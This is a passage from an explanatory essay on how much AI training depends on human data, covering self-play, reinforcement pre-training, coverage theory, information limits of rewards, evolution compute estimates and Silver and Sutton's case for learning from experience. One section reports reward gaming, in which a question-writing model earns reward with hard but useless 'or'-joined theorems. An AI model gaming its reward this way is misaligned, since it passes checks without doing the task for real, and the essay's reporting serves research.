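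Chen and colleagues describe these as real gains in reasoning, but the evidence for that is much stronger in multiplication than in algebra. When they rewarded the model only for using the right answer format, its score rose to just 82.6% in multiplication, but it reached 55.3% in linear equations, more than two thirds of the full gain on that task. The model also didn't have to learn to ask better questions, since it still reached 93.4% in multiplication and 56.3% in linear equations when the question-writer was left untrained. The scores are the best from each 100-step run, so they somewhat overstate the model's performance.

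All three systems started from models pretrained on human text, and the one Chen and colleagues used had also been fine-tuned to follow instructions. A network with random parameters could not have written a working program or a sensible algebra question, so the loop would have had nothing to improve.

### Why invented questions go bad

A model rewarded only for writing difficult questions can earn its reward with questions that teach nothing. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports this happening in a long run in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step of a proof. The model increasingly wrote theorems whose conclusions joined several alternatives with "or", and by the end more than 80% of its theorems had this form. They were hard for the solver but of little use for proving anything else.

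The researchers fixed this by asking the question-writer for questions related to theorems the solver had not yet proved. A third copy of the model, the Guide, scored each question for relevance and clarity, and the researchers multiplied the question-writer's reward by that score. They estimate that with unlimited training, this method would solve 7% more of the target theorems than ordinary reinforcement learning.

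After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model had also proved more of the 3,323 target theorems than a related model with 671 billion parameters. But the comparison favors the smaller model, which made about 1,600 attempts at each theorem while training on those same theorems, whereas the larger model made four attempts at each.

The fix reintroduced human judgement. To write the Guide's instructions, the researchers ran a long test, read the questions it produced, and told the Guide to penalize the flaws they noticed. In addition, most of the target theorems were translations of problems from an existing mathematics collection.

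Some later methods use human material again. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes R-Few, which uses labelled examples, and SPICE, which builds questions and answers from documents. *J-Zero* (2026) still starts without outside data, but adds a judge alongside the challenger and solver.

### Reinforcement learning on ordinary text

Another line of research keeps the human text but changes how the model learns from it. In reinforcement pre-training (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the model reads part of a document, reasons about what comes next and then predicts the next token. It receives a reward of 1 if the prediction matches the document and 0 if it doesn't, so any text can supply the correct answers for training.

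Training started from a 14-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, and used 4,428 competition problems with their solutions. The trained model predicted 23.8% of the hardest tokens correctly. The original model got 20.4% right when it predicted directly, but only 1.4% when it reasoned first. So although it could already reason about mathematics problems, it had to learn how to use reasoning to predict tokens.

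A reward of 0 or 1 gives no credit to reasoning that makes the right token more likely without quite leading to it. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, therefore used the reward

log p(next token | text and reasoning) − log p̄(next token | text),

where p̄ comes from a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts without reasoning. If the reasoning raises the token's probability from 20% to 40%, it earns about 0.69. If the probability falls to 10%, it loses the same amount. Unlike a final answer marked right or wrong, this gives the model something to learn from at almost every attempt.

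They tested the method on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen base model, using a billion tokens of academic papers, textbooks and web pages. A second copy learned from the same text by ordinary prediction. The table gives averages on mathematics and science tests, before and after identical fine-tuning and reinforcement learning:

| Extra training on text | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30.3 | 39.3 |
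| Ordinary prediction | 30.9 | 39.9 |
| RLP | 36.0 | 42.5 |

A model can learn more from human text when it is rewarded for useful reasoning than when it only imitates the text, and about half of this advantage remained after later training. But the method was used at the end of pretraining, after the model had learned to write reasoning that could help. A network with random parameters would produce random tokens, which would not help it predict the next word.

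In *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for predicting the meaning of the next sentence, with another model judging the match. They couldn't start from a base model, because the model first had to be able to follow instructions. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, supervised fine-tuning raised the AIME 2024 score from 7.3% to 20.6%, and the new method then raised it to 27.2%. Imitation, in the form of supervised fine-tuning, therefore accounted for about two thirds of the improvement over the pretrained model.

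### Leaving out human text

Without pretraining, learning from sparse rewards is very difficult even in small worlds. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) describes a simple grid world in which pretrained networks learned a task that networks starting from random parameters could not learn at all.

A little pretraining may not be enough for language. In *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025), a language model started from random parameters and first learned to predict words. It then alternated between prediction and reinforcement learning in a game that rewarded successful communication. Its reward did not rise in any of four runs, and its output soon turned into nonsense.

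AlphaGeometry, a DeepMind system from 2024, avoided sparse rewards by learning from program-generated proofs. The program drew random diagrams, deduced everything it could about them and kept the steps behind each conclusion. This produced about 100 million theorems with proofs. Starting from random parameters, a language model learned from these to suggest points and lines to add to a diagram, and a deduction program worked out the other steps of the proof. Together they solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

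The model was trained without human proofs, but it still learned by imitation, from proofs that a program generated. People had written the deduction rules and the formal language, which covers only part of geometry. A system trained only on that language can't read a problem written in English.

Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) came closer to a general replacement for human text in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*. They trained two networks together, both from random parameters. The generator, trained by reinforcement learning, writes short computer programs that each print a sequence of bytes. The learner trains on those bytes by ordinary prediction.

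The researchers first considered rewarding the generator for sequences that were hard to predict, but it could have earned that reward by printing random bytes. Instead, they measure how the learner's parameters have changed over the second half of training so far, and reward a sequence more if learning from it would change the parameters strongly in the same direction. A sequence the learner has mastered would hardly change them, and random bytes would change them in unrelated directions.

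The generator found a program for the Fibonacci sequence by round 512, whereas drawing programs at random would be expected to take more than 53,000. As training went on, the learner also got better at predicting English text, images, speech and music, none of which it had trained on. After a few examples, it could reverse a string or add two numbers.

This is evidence that some of what a model gains from human text is general skill at finding patterns, which it can learn from other sources. But the models had fewer than 25 million parameters, and predicting English bytes better falls far short of answering a question in English. On text and code, data from a simple hand-designed grammar worked better than self-play. The researchers also used some real text and DNA to choose the training settings, though not to train the networks.

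Cowsik and colleagues don't see their method as a replacement for natural data, because no amount of computing can recover facts about a particular world. A model trained on invented sequences can learn to continue a pattern, but it can't learn from them that Paris is the capital of France or what the word "capital" means. The method may be more practical as preparation for training on human text. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) found that training on data generated by simple algorithms can give models abilities that ordinary text doesn't, and that the benefits last through later fine-tuning.

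Nobody seems to have reported a language model that learned to reason in a human language by reinforcement learning starting from random parameters. The nearest results are in formal languages. Bailey and colleagues mention a 2024 system by Poesia and colleagues that builds mathematics from axioms alone.

AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for proving theorems in Lean, used far more human material. DeepMind pretrained its network on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then trained it to imitate about 300,000 steps from human-written proofs. The system then practised by reinforcement learning, with a tree search like AlphaZero's, on about 80 million formal statements that a language model had translated from roughly a million human-written problems.

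At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest. AlphaGeometry 2 solved a fourth, which brought their combined score to the silver-medal standard. Like AlphaGo, AlphaProof learned from human data first and from trial and error afterwards. It needed human problems partly because most of mathematics has no equivalent of AlphaGeometry's random diagrams, from which a program can derive millions of worthwhile theorems.

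### The work that people still do

As models rely less on human solutions, developers need more tasks for them to practise on. Easy tasks teach a model less as it improves, so someone also has to provide harder ones. Agents need an environment to work in as well. A programming task might include a copy of a software project, the tools to change it and a set of tests. The tests have to accept every correct fix and reject incorrect ones, or training will reward the wrong behaviour.

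People also write the grading criteria, or *rubrics*, for tasks that no test can check. Even the methods that used no human-written questions needed some human work. Chen and colleagues had to revise their prompts by hand to get usable problems, especially in programming, where the tests the model wrote were often hard for a program to read.

Environments are expensive to build, but a model can attempt the same task thousands of times, whereas a worked solution gives it only one example to imitate. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Removing human demonstrations may therefore shift human work into building tasks rather than eliminate it.

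## How much search does human data save?

Human data saves search by making success common enough to learn from. In Go, Silver and colleagues estimated that it saved just a few hours of training. Nobody has trained a language model to reason without human text, so any estimate for language has to come from theory or from comparisons with other kinds of search.

### The cost of poor coverage

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, worked out how the cost of learning depends on coverage, the probability that the starting policy gives to good answers. Their learner starts from a base model π_ref and looks for the policy π* that maximises

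average reward − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The KL term is a penalty for departing from the base model, like the one that kept Diplodocus close to human play, and β sets its size. The *coverage coefficient* is

C = max π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x),

where the maximum is over all prompts x and answers y. It is the largest factor by which training has to raise the probability of any answer, so a high coefficient means poor coverage.

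Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, β is 0.02, and the base model gets a question right once in a million attempts. The best policy multiplies the probability of every right answer by e^50, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. Nearly all the probability ends up on right answers, making each one about a million times more likely than under the base model, so C is about a million. If the base model got the question right 15.6% of the time, C would be about 6.4.

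A learner that only samples from the base model obviously needs about a million attempts to find a one-in-a-million answer. Foster and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, a cleverer method can't do much better. Any method that works on all problems of their kind must, on some of them, generate a number of answers at least proportional to the smallest of

C, e^(1/(2β)) and e^(β²d/2),

unless it asks for scores on at least an eighth of all possible answers. Here d is the number of features that describe an answer. With β at 0.02 and 100,000 features, the second and third quantities are about 7 × 10^10 and 5 × 10^8. C is the smallest, so the learner needs on the order of a million samples.

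The proof uses a single question with one hidden answer that earns a high reward. The learner may change the model's parameters and sample from the changed model, but the hidden answer becomes likely only if the change points almost exactly towards it. There are so many possible directions that trying them blindly takes even longer than sampling from the base model.

The theorem rests on strong assumptions. Training can only reweight a fixed set of features, which is like freezing all of a neural network except its last layer. This reweighting must be able to produce the best policy. The learner also gets no information about an answer until the model has generated it, so it can't take a promising answer from another source, such as a person or a separate search program.

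Real training is often easier than the worst case in the proof, which has only one question. R1-Zero could learn from easier questions and return to the harder ones with better coverage. The theorem therefore doesn't predict how long a particular training run will take, but it rules out a general method that makes the quality of the starting model irrelevant.

Poor coverage adds more to the work of generating answers than to the work of checking them. Foster and colleagues describe a method that samples many pairs of answers but collects scores for a pair only when it differs enough from those already scored. The number of scores it needs does not grow with C, although the number of samples does. This would help most where checking takes a lot of work, for example when an expert has to read each proof.

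Generating answers can also take less computation if the learner can return to a partial answer and continue from there. Under further assumptions, the computation needed then depends on coverage at each token instead of coverage of the whole answer. If a solution has 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time, the coverage coefficient is about a million for the whole solution but only 2 for a single step. Salimans and Chen gained a similar advantage in Montezuma's Revenge by starting practice from points along a demonstration.

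*A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) measures a problem's difficulty by how many tokens the base model writes before it first reaches a correct solution. The success rate is then the chance that the model reaches one within the length limit. Raising the limit can therefore increase the success rate without any change to the model, as probably happened when DeepSeek raised it for R1-Zero.

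### What one attempt can teach

Human text also provides far more information per token than a pass-or-fail reward does. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated the difference in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). He measured it in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.

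Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. A model that knows how common each token is needs only about 11. Once pretraining is well under way, the model can predict the next token fairly well from the preceding text, and Ord estimates that seeing the token then provides about 3 bits.

A pass-or-fail reward provides at most one bit of information for a whole attempt. If the attempt is 10,000 tokens long, that is at most 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less than in pretraining. If an agent writes a million tokens before it passes or fails, the reward provides about three million times less per token than pretraining does.

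Even one bit is optimistic, because an attempt provides that much only when success and failure are equally likely. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average information is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

A demonstration works the other way round. Being shown a right answer provides log₂(1/p) bits, which is more when the model was unlikely to find it:

| Model's success rate | One pass-or-fail attempt | One right answer shown |
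| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 15.6% | 0.62 bits | 2.7 bits |
| 1% | 0.08 bits | 6.6 bits |
| One in a million | 0.00002 bits | 20 bits |

In the last row, the model would need more than 900,000 attempts to get as much information as from one demonstration. That is close to the million samples in the coverage example because both calculations describe the same search for a rare success.

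These figures are upper limits, and Ord warns against reading too much into them. A model may not absorb all the information it receives, and some information is worth much more than the rest. For example, whether an attempt succeeded is always relevant to the task, unlike the exact wording of a hasty forum comment, which hardly matters.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) develops this reply. Reinforcement learning can noticeably improve a language model in as few as ten training steps, which would be puzzling if only the number of bits mattered. The essay argues that most of the bits in pretraining go toward predicting words unrelated to the task, while the few bits in a reward are all about success. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) makes a similar argument about training that can change only a few parameters. A model trained this way by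 imitation must absorb many irrelevant details, whereas 16 pass-or-fail attempts at a question provide at most 16 bits, all of them relevant.

Even if the reward doesn't depend on irrelevant details, the update changes the probability of every token in an answer. If successes had a weight of 1 and failures a weight of 0, the update would train the model to imitate its own successful answers, including their incidental words. GRPO reduces this problem by subtracting the group's average reward from each answer's reward. The updates to a phrase that is equally common in right and wrong answers then roughly cancel over many answers. A single successful answer gives little evidence of which of its thousands of tokens mattered, so the method still needs many answers.

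Rewards can also carry more than one bit, most obviously by giving partial credit, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a finer score. Guidance at every step provides much more information. AlphaGo Zero got this guidance from search, and DeepSeek-V4 got it from specialist models that rated every token. Both needed a way to judge the steps, which for language is usually another model trained on human text.

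The information argument is therefore weak evidence about how much a good base model can gain from reinforcement learning, but stronger evidence about learning a language from scratch, which takes far too many bits for reinforcement learning to supply. Even *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* accepts that reinforcement learning works only when the base model needs to change fairly little.

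Ord thinks reinforcement learning has succeeded because it teaches narrow skills in depth, while pretraining provides breadth. A model trained on internet text learns about fashion and Ming dynasty politics even if its developers care only about programming. Without that text, the model would need separate tasks for each subject and would have to search for early rewards in each one.

### Five million games and five million answers

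AlphaGo Zero and R1-Zero made a similar number of attempts. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its three-day run. The settings in *DeepSeek-R1* imply that R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers, with 512 in each of 10,400 training steps.

| | AlphaGo Zero, three-day run | R1-Zero |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human data before practice | None | 14.8 trillion tokens, including some AI-written text |
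| Attempts | 4.9 million games | 5.3 million answers |
| Length of an attempt | Roughly 150 moves | Up to about 65,000 tokens |
| Success rate at the start | One side wins every game | 15.6% on AIME 2024 |
| Guidance during an attempt | A search result for every move | None |

A game and an answer are very different units, so comparing their counts doesn't show that 14.8 trillion tokens of pretraining saved nothing. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations before each move, or more than a trillion over the whole run. Its network trained on 700,000 batches of 2,048 positions, about 1.4 billion examples. The search provided a training target for each of these examples, while R1-Zero had only the final scores of its answers to learn from.

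The tasks also differ in breadth, since AlphaGo Zero learned one game and R1-Zero practised several subjects, on questions written in ordinary language. The 14.8 trillion tokens shouldn't be counted with the attempts at solving problems, because they were text used for prediction training.

In both runs, though, the final results provided little information. Five million wins or losses, or five million right or wrong answers, contain at most five million bits, less than one megabyte. By Ord's estimate of 3 bits per token, R1-Zero's pretraining data could have provided about 5.5 million megabytes.

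AlphaGo Zero became superhuman without learning from human games. It could do so because the rules of Go, which fit on a page, already determine the best move in every position. Working out good moves from the rules takes a great deal of computing but no further information about the world. The amount of outside information a system needs is therefore a poor measure of Go's difficulty. It is a better measure for language, whose conventions have to come from people.

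Self-play gave AlphaGo Zero a winner to learn from in its first game, but a language model that writes random tokens has no similar source of early rewards. If a reward requires ten particular tokens in a row, and the model picks each at random from a vocabulary of 100,000, it will succeed about once in 10^50 attempts. After pretraining, DeepSeek's base model solved AIME questions in about one of every six or seven attempts.

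That difference is not a fair estimate of the saving, because no sensible developer would search so blindly. Training could start with one-token answers and move to longer ones, much as the Generals.io program started with the players' bases close together. But nobody has found a series of tasks that leads from random tokens to solving problems written in English, so we don't know how much search the best alternative to pretraining would need.

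### Natural selection had nobody to copy

Natural selection produced human intelligence without any examples of intelligent behaviour to imitate. It acted only through differences in which animals survived and reproduced. Intelligence can therefore arise in principle without imitation, although this search took hundreds of millions of years.

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computation that search involved. The report tries to predict how much computing it would take to train an AI system powerful enough to transform the economy. One of its benchmarks is all the computation in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons:

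1. The first neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10^16 seconds.
2. For most of that time, the typical ancestor was probably tiny. Cotra assumes that it resembled a nematode, a small worm, and that its nervous system performed about 10,000 operations per second.
3. About 10^21 such animals were alive at any one time, which gives 10^25 operations per second.
4. Multiplying this by 10^16 seconds gives about 10^41 operations.

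The largest known training run in Epoch AI's figures, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations. Evolution's total is 200 trillion times as large. The computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate it would take about 20 years to reach evolution's total. Newer models may already have used several times as much computation as Grok 4, but that would shorten the time by only a year or two.

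The 10^41 figure is very rough. Cotra says that the estimates behind it were not thoroughly investigated, and the distribution built around it spans many orders of magnitude. It also excludes the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment. Sempere points out in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report* (2022) that a simulation of evolution would have to compute what the animals saw and felt as well as how their neurons responded. AlphaGo's environment was a Go board, which takes almost no computation to simulate. Running Minecraft takes roughly 500 billion operations a second, and simulating a whole planet with a detailed atmosphere could be beyond any current supercomputer. Nobody knows how detailed a simulated world has to be for intelligence to evolve in it.

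A single success is also weak evidence of how much computation the search usually takes. Even if intelligence evolves on only one in a million suitable planets, the inhabitants of that planet will see that the search succeeded there. Finding intelligence this way might then take far more computation than evolution used on one planet.

There are also good reasons to think 10^41 is too high. Cotra expects engineers could improve on natural selection because it was not designed to save computation. The number of animals depended on how many the environment could feed, and was probably much larger than the search needed. Survival was a noisy test of intelligence, since a clever animal might starve in a drought while a less clever one lived. An artificial environment could test the desired ability directly.

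Cotra also argues from what AI had achieved by 2020. AlphaStar's training used about 10^23 operations, about as many as all the nervous systems in the estimate would have performed in a hundredth of a second. If machine learning were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the earliest animals with neurons. This is good evidence that training an AI can take far less computation than evolution did. But because AlphaStar relied heavily on human data, it isn't good evidence that the same is true without such data.

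### Pretraining as a substitute for evolution

Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, thinks human text gives language models the kind of start that evolution gives animals. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), he calls pretraining "crappy evolution", meaning a poor substitute for evolution, but one that is possible with current technology.

Karpathy's view draws on a failed attempt at OpenAI to do without it. He worked on a system that was supposed to learn to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse. It started with random clicks and keystrokes, which rarely earned a reward, and he now thinks the project came far too early. Developers now build such systems on top of language models, which can already recognize a web page and interpret the words on a button.

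Patel asked Karpathy about the view of Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, that machines should learn from their own experience, as animals do. Karpathy replied that animals don't start from nothing. A zebra can run within minutes of being born, so most of that ability must come from evolution, not practice. If a newborn animal inherits the results of a very long search, its quick learning doesn't show that a network with random parameters could learn as quickly.

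Patel objected that evolution and pretraining provide different things. The human genome is far too small to describe every connection in the brain. By Cotra's figures, it contains about 750 megabytes and the brain has at least 10^14 synapses, or about one bit for every 17,000 synapses. Evolution must therefore have found a compact way to build a brain that can learn, and people learn most of what they know later. Pretraining on text mainly provides the results of learning, such as facts, proofs and finished programs.

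Karpathy accepted much of this, but said that pretraining gives a model both knowledge and general methods for finding and continuing patterns. One sign of these methods is *in-context learning*, in which a model learns a new pattern from examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters. Karpathy suspects that the knowledge may hold models back by making them rely too much on what they remember. He would like to remove some of it and keep what he calls the "cognitive core".

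Cowsik and colleagues' experiment gives some support to this distinction, since their small networks learned to continue simple patterns without any human text. But it doesn't show that the general methods and the knowledge can be separated in a large model. Recognising which patterns are useful may require a good deal of knowledge about the world.

If evolution supplied the ability to learn but not the knowledge, 10^41 operations is a poor yardstick for everything that pretraining does. A closer comparison for knowledge is what one person learns in a lifetime. Cotra estimates that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations in its first 32 years. That figure includes learning from human data, though, because people spend much of those years learning from parents, teachers and books.

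The two biological estimates are 17 orders of magnitude apart, and the training of language models lies between them:

| Process | Operations |
| --- | --- |
| A human brain, from birth to age 32 | 10^24 |
| Pretraining of R1-Zero's base model | 3 × 10^24 |
| Training of Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 |
| Cotra's estimate for a search over genome-sized designs | 3 × 10^33 |
| Animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 |

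The fourth row is Cotra's estimate for a more efficient version of evolution's search. It assumes that researchers could describe a brain-sized model with about as many parameters as the genome has bytes, and train those parameters with methods about as efficient as today's. This would take about 30 million times less compute than evolution, but still several million times more than training Grok 4. Cotra doubts that researchers could soon design such a compact description, since they don't know how the genome directs brain growth.

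Training methods have also improved faster than Cotra expected. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of the forecast, reports that training efficiency has improved about threefold a year, rather than the roughly 30% Cotra assumed. Six years of threefold improvement would cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about 700. But most of that progress came from models that learn from human text, and it may not carry over to a search that uses no human text. KataGo, which plays Go, is still the clearest example of such savings without human data.

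## Does starting from human data limit what a system can reach?

Human data can help a system learn a skill much faster, but it might also lower the level the system eventually reaches. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two of the best-known researchers in reinforcement learning, think AI must learn mainly from its own experience to go far beyond human ability.

If a system only imitates people, its training objective limits what it can reach. Following imitation with reinforcement learning removes that limit from the objective, although the system may still stay close to human habits. Critics of human data often treat these two cases as the same.

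### The limit on pure imitation

Imitation training minimises the average of −log π(a | s) over the actions that people took, where π(a | s) is the probability that the model chooses action a in situation s. If people choose that action with probability h(a | s), the average is smallest when π equals h. The ideal imitator therefore makes every choice as often as people do. Any departure raises the average, even one that leads to better play.

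Suppose that in some Go position 60% of players choose a losing move and 40% choose a winning one. A policy that copies these proportions has an average cross-entropy loss of 0.67. A policy that plays the winning move 99% of the time has a loss of 2.77, so further training on the human moves would push it back towards the losing move.

A program that learns by imitating people can still beat them. If 60% of players find the winning move in every position, a program that always chooses the move its policy rates most probable always plays the winning move. But when most players make the same mistake, the program makes it every time.

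Predicting what people write can also be harder than writing it. In 2023, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the example of a list of products of two prime numbers, each followed by the primes themselves. The person who made the list only had to multiply, but a model has to factor each product to predict the primes, which is much harder. A perfect predictor would therefore need some abilities that the writers lacked. But it would still generate the kind of text people write, because training it to imitate them doesn't reward using those abilities for anything else.

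### Why reinforcement learning may stay near its start

A reward for winning a game or solving a problem doesn't depend on whether a person would have acted the same way. A system trained on such a reward can still stay close to human behaviour, partly because it learns only from the actions it tries.

Suppose a familiar method solves a type of problem 60% of the time and an unfamiliar one would solve it 95% of the time, but a pretrained model uses the unfamiliar method only once in a billion attempts. In a run of 5.3 million attempts, like R1-Zero's, the better method has about a 0.5% chance of appearing even once. Meanwhile, each success with the familiar method makes the model more likely to use it again.

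Starting from random play doesn't necessarily make a system explore better. AlphaGo estimated that a person would play move 37 one time in ten thousand. About 325 points on the board were empty then, so a random player would have tried the move roughly 30 times as often. But a random player would have played the rest of the game badly, so the result would have shown very little about whether the move was good.

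The other common restraint is a penalty for departing from human behaviour. If training maximises the average reward minus β KL(π ‖ π_ref), the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to

π_ref(a) × e^(r(a)/β),

where π_ref is the human-trained policy and r(a) is the action's reward. Suppose π_ref uses a better method once in a million attempts, and that method earns 1 point more than the usual one. With β at 0.1, its probability is multiplied by about 22,000 relative to the usual method's, which brings it to only 2%. With β at 0.05, it reaches 99.8%.

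A strong, fixed penalty can keep a system close to human behaviour no matter how long it practises or how well it explores. Developers can avoid this by weakening the penalty or by updating the reference policy during training, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero.

Human judges can also limit a system. Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that rewards based on people's judgements usually lead to an "impenetrable ceiling", because the system can't discover strategies that the judges undervalue. However, that ceiling depends on what people can recognise, and they can often recognise things they can't do themselves, as with the simulated robot's backflip.

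### The case for learning from experience

Silver and Sutton accept that human data has given language models far greater breadth than the game programs had. But they argue that most of the human data that could improve a strong system is already in use or soon will be, and that it can't contain theorems or scientific breakthroughs nobody has found yet. A system's own experience supplies new data, which can become more demanding as the system improves.

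They propose *grounded* rewards, which measure what an action does in the world. An expert who rates a cake recipe by reading it has to guess how the cake will taste, but someone who eats the cake can report how it tasted. If a user wants to get fitter, the reward could combine heart rate, sleep and steps, and the formula could be corrected over time based on how satisfied the user is. People would still set the goals, but they wouldn't have to approve each action in advance.

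Silver and Sutton also worry that a system trained on human reasoning inherits its errors. A model trained to think as people did 5,000 years ago might explain a physical event in terms of spirits, and one trained on the ideas of 300 years ago would explain it with Newton's mechanics. People moved past these ideas by making hypotheses and running experiments, so an AI system must also be able to test what it has learned.

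This is a good argument for letting a system test its beliefs, but a weaker argument for starting it without any. The physicists who replaced Newton's mechanics had studied it first. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student, describes a similar process behind major discoveries, in which someone first absorbs existing knowledge and then uses experience to form new concepts.

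AlphaProof, the main example in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, started from human data. According to Silver and Sutton, it began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more. The paper is therefore better read as a case for making experience the main source of learning than as a case against starting from human data.

Sutton made his best-known argument earlier, in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Looking back over 70 years of AI research, he concluded that general methods that use more computation eventually outperform others by a large margin. Researchers tend to treat the available computing power as fixed, so they build in their own knowledge to get a quick improvement. But if computing power doubles every 18 months, it grows about 100 times in ten years. Search and learning can use all of that increase, but a handwritten rule about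 Go doesn't improve with it. Sutton concluded that systems designed around people's ideas of their own thinking are eventually outperformed, a conclusion reposted in *Building-in how we think we think* (2019).

It isn't obvious how this lesson applies to pretraining. Text is not a handwritten rule, and a larger model can learn more from it. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that language models are both a positive and a negative example of the lesson. Internet text let developers use enormous amounts of computation, but the supply is finite, and he expects that relying on it will eventually hold models back.

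He also said there is "nothing wrong with prior knowledge". He objects that researchers who value it have tended to neglect learning, and that the parameters of today's language models stop changing once people start using the models. Javed said on the same podcast that developers can do as much pretraining as they want, as long as the model keeps learning afterwards. In the abstract of a February 2026 talk, *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) likewise argues for experience because it can keep adding new knowledge.

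### Novel or good

In *AI Creativity and Discovery*, another 2026 talk, Sutton makes a more specific claim about supervised learning, which includes imitation. He starts from an old joke about a reviewer who calls a paper novel and good, but adds that the good parts are not novel and the novel parts are not good. Sutton thinks this applies exactly to generative AI. Output that follows the training data is good because the data was good. A random choice can take the model away from the data and produce something novel, but the model has no way to evaluate it.

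Sutton describes discovery as three steps: producing varied possibilities, evaluating them and keeping the best. Evolution, scientific research and reinforcement learning all work this way. He argues that a pretrained model can produce varied possibilities but can't evaluate them. If a user asks for twenty pictures, evaluates them and picks one, the model and user together have made a discovery.

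A model trained on human data can produce output that is both novel and good. For example, a model that has learned to multiply can give the correct product of two numbers that nobody has multiplied before. The novelty is modest, but the model can get the answer right without luck or a source to copy because it has learned a general rule.

Pretraining can also teach a model to evaluate its work to some extent. DeepSeek-V3-Base sometimes rechecked its reasoning before it had any reinforcement learning. But these checks can be wrong, and nothing in pretraining makes a model retain what it finds. Sutton is more convincing when he says that reliable discovery needs a test that doesn't depend on the model's own learned tendencies.

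### Two companies with little to show yet

Silver left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. In April 2026, the company raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of about $5 billion. Muvija M of Reuters reported that this was Europe's largest seed round to date. The company says it wants to build a "superlearner" that discovers knowledge and skills from its own experience "without relying on human data". In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by the investor Sequoia, Huang and Lin say the approach involves no pre-training or imitation.

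In WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, Silver compares human data to a fossil fuel that has provided "an amazing shortcut", and systems that learn for themselves to a renewable fuel. But he expects attempts to build superintelligence out of language models to fail, because such models learn from human intelligence instead of building their own.

When it raised the money, Ineffable had no product, revenue or public roadmap, according to The Next Web's *Sequoia and Nvidia back AlphaGo creator David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence*. It has since arranged computing power from Google Cloud and hired well-known researchers, but it doesn't appear to have published any results. Its case rests on Silver's earlier work on AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, which learned games with exact rules and a clear winner.

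The team also knows from experience how hard it can be to train a system without human data. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that three of the six had worked with Silver on AlphaStar. Without human games, AlphaStar could barely play StarCraft.

Sutton announced Oak Lab in July 2026, after he and Javed left another AI startup, Keen Technologies. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) describes the lab's goal as an agent that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. Javed told Sequoia Capital that a trillion-parameter model on 20 watts is impossible with current technology but could be feasible in five to ten years.

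Neural networks tend to lose their ability to learn over a long period of training. Sutton's group has published a method in *Nature*, called *continual backpropagation*, that reduces this problem. Ordinary training gives a network random parameters only at the start. Continual backpropagation also occasionally resets a little-used unit's parameters to small random values, so that the network always has some fresh units to learn with.

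This is progress towards a network that can keep learning, but it is far from an agent that learns science or language from experience. Sutton has also proposed a broader design, called Oak, in which an agent forms increasingly abstract concepts from its experience. The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says the AI industry has lost its way* reports that he considers Oak out of reach until networks can learn continually without forgetting what they knew. On the Sequoia podcast, he said he hoped to have much better methods for such learning within a couple of years.

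The two companies seem to disagree about what experience should consist of. Huang and Lin describe Ineffable's system as learning in "a world built to teach it". Sutton thinks any simulation that people write is tiny and inaccurate compared with the real world. Javed gives the example of a drone that navigates by echoes, like a bat. Engineers would have to understand the task before they could simulate it properly, but a drone could work out how to do it by learning from its own flights. If that is right, a system trained in a simulation could avoid human data and still be limited by what the simulation's builders knew.

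### Two proofs that nobody had found

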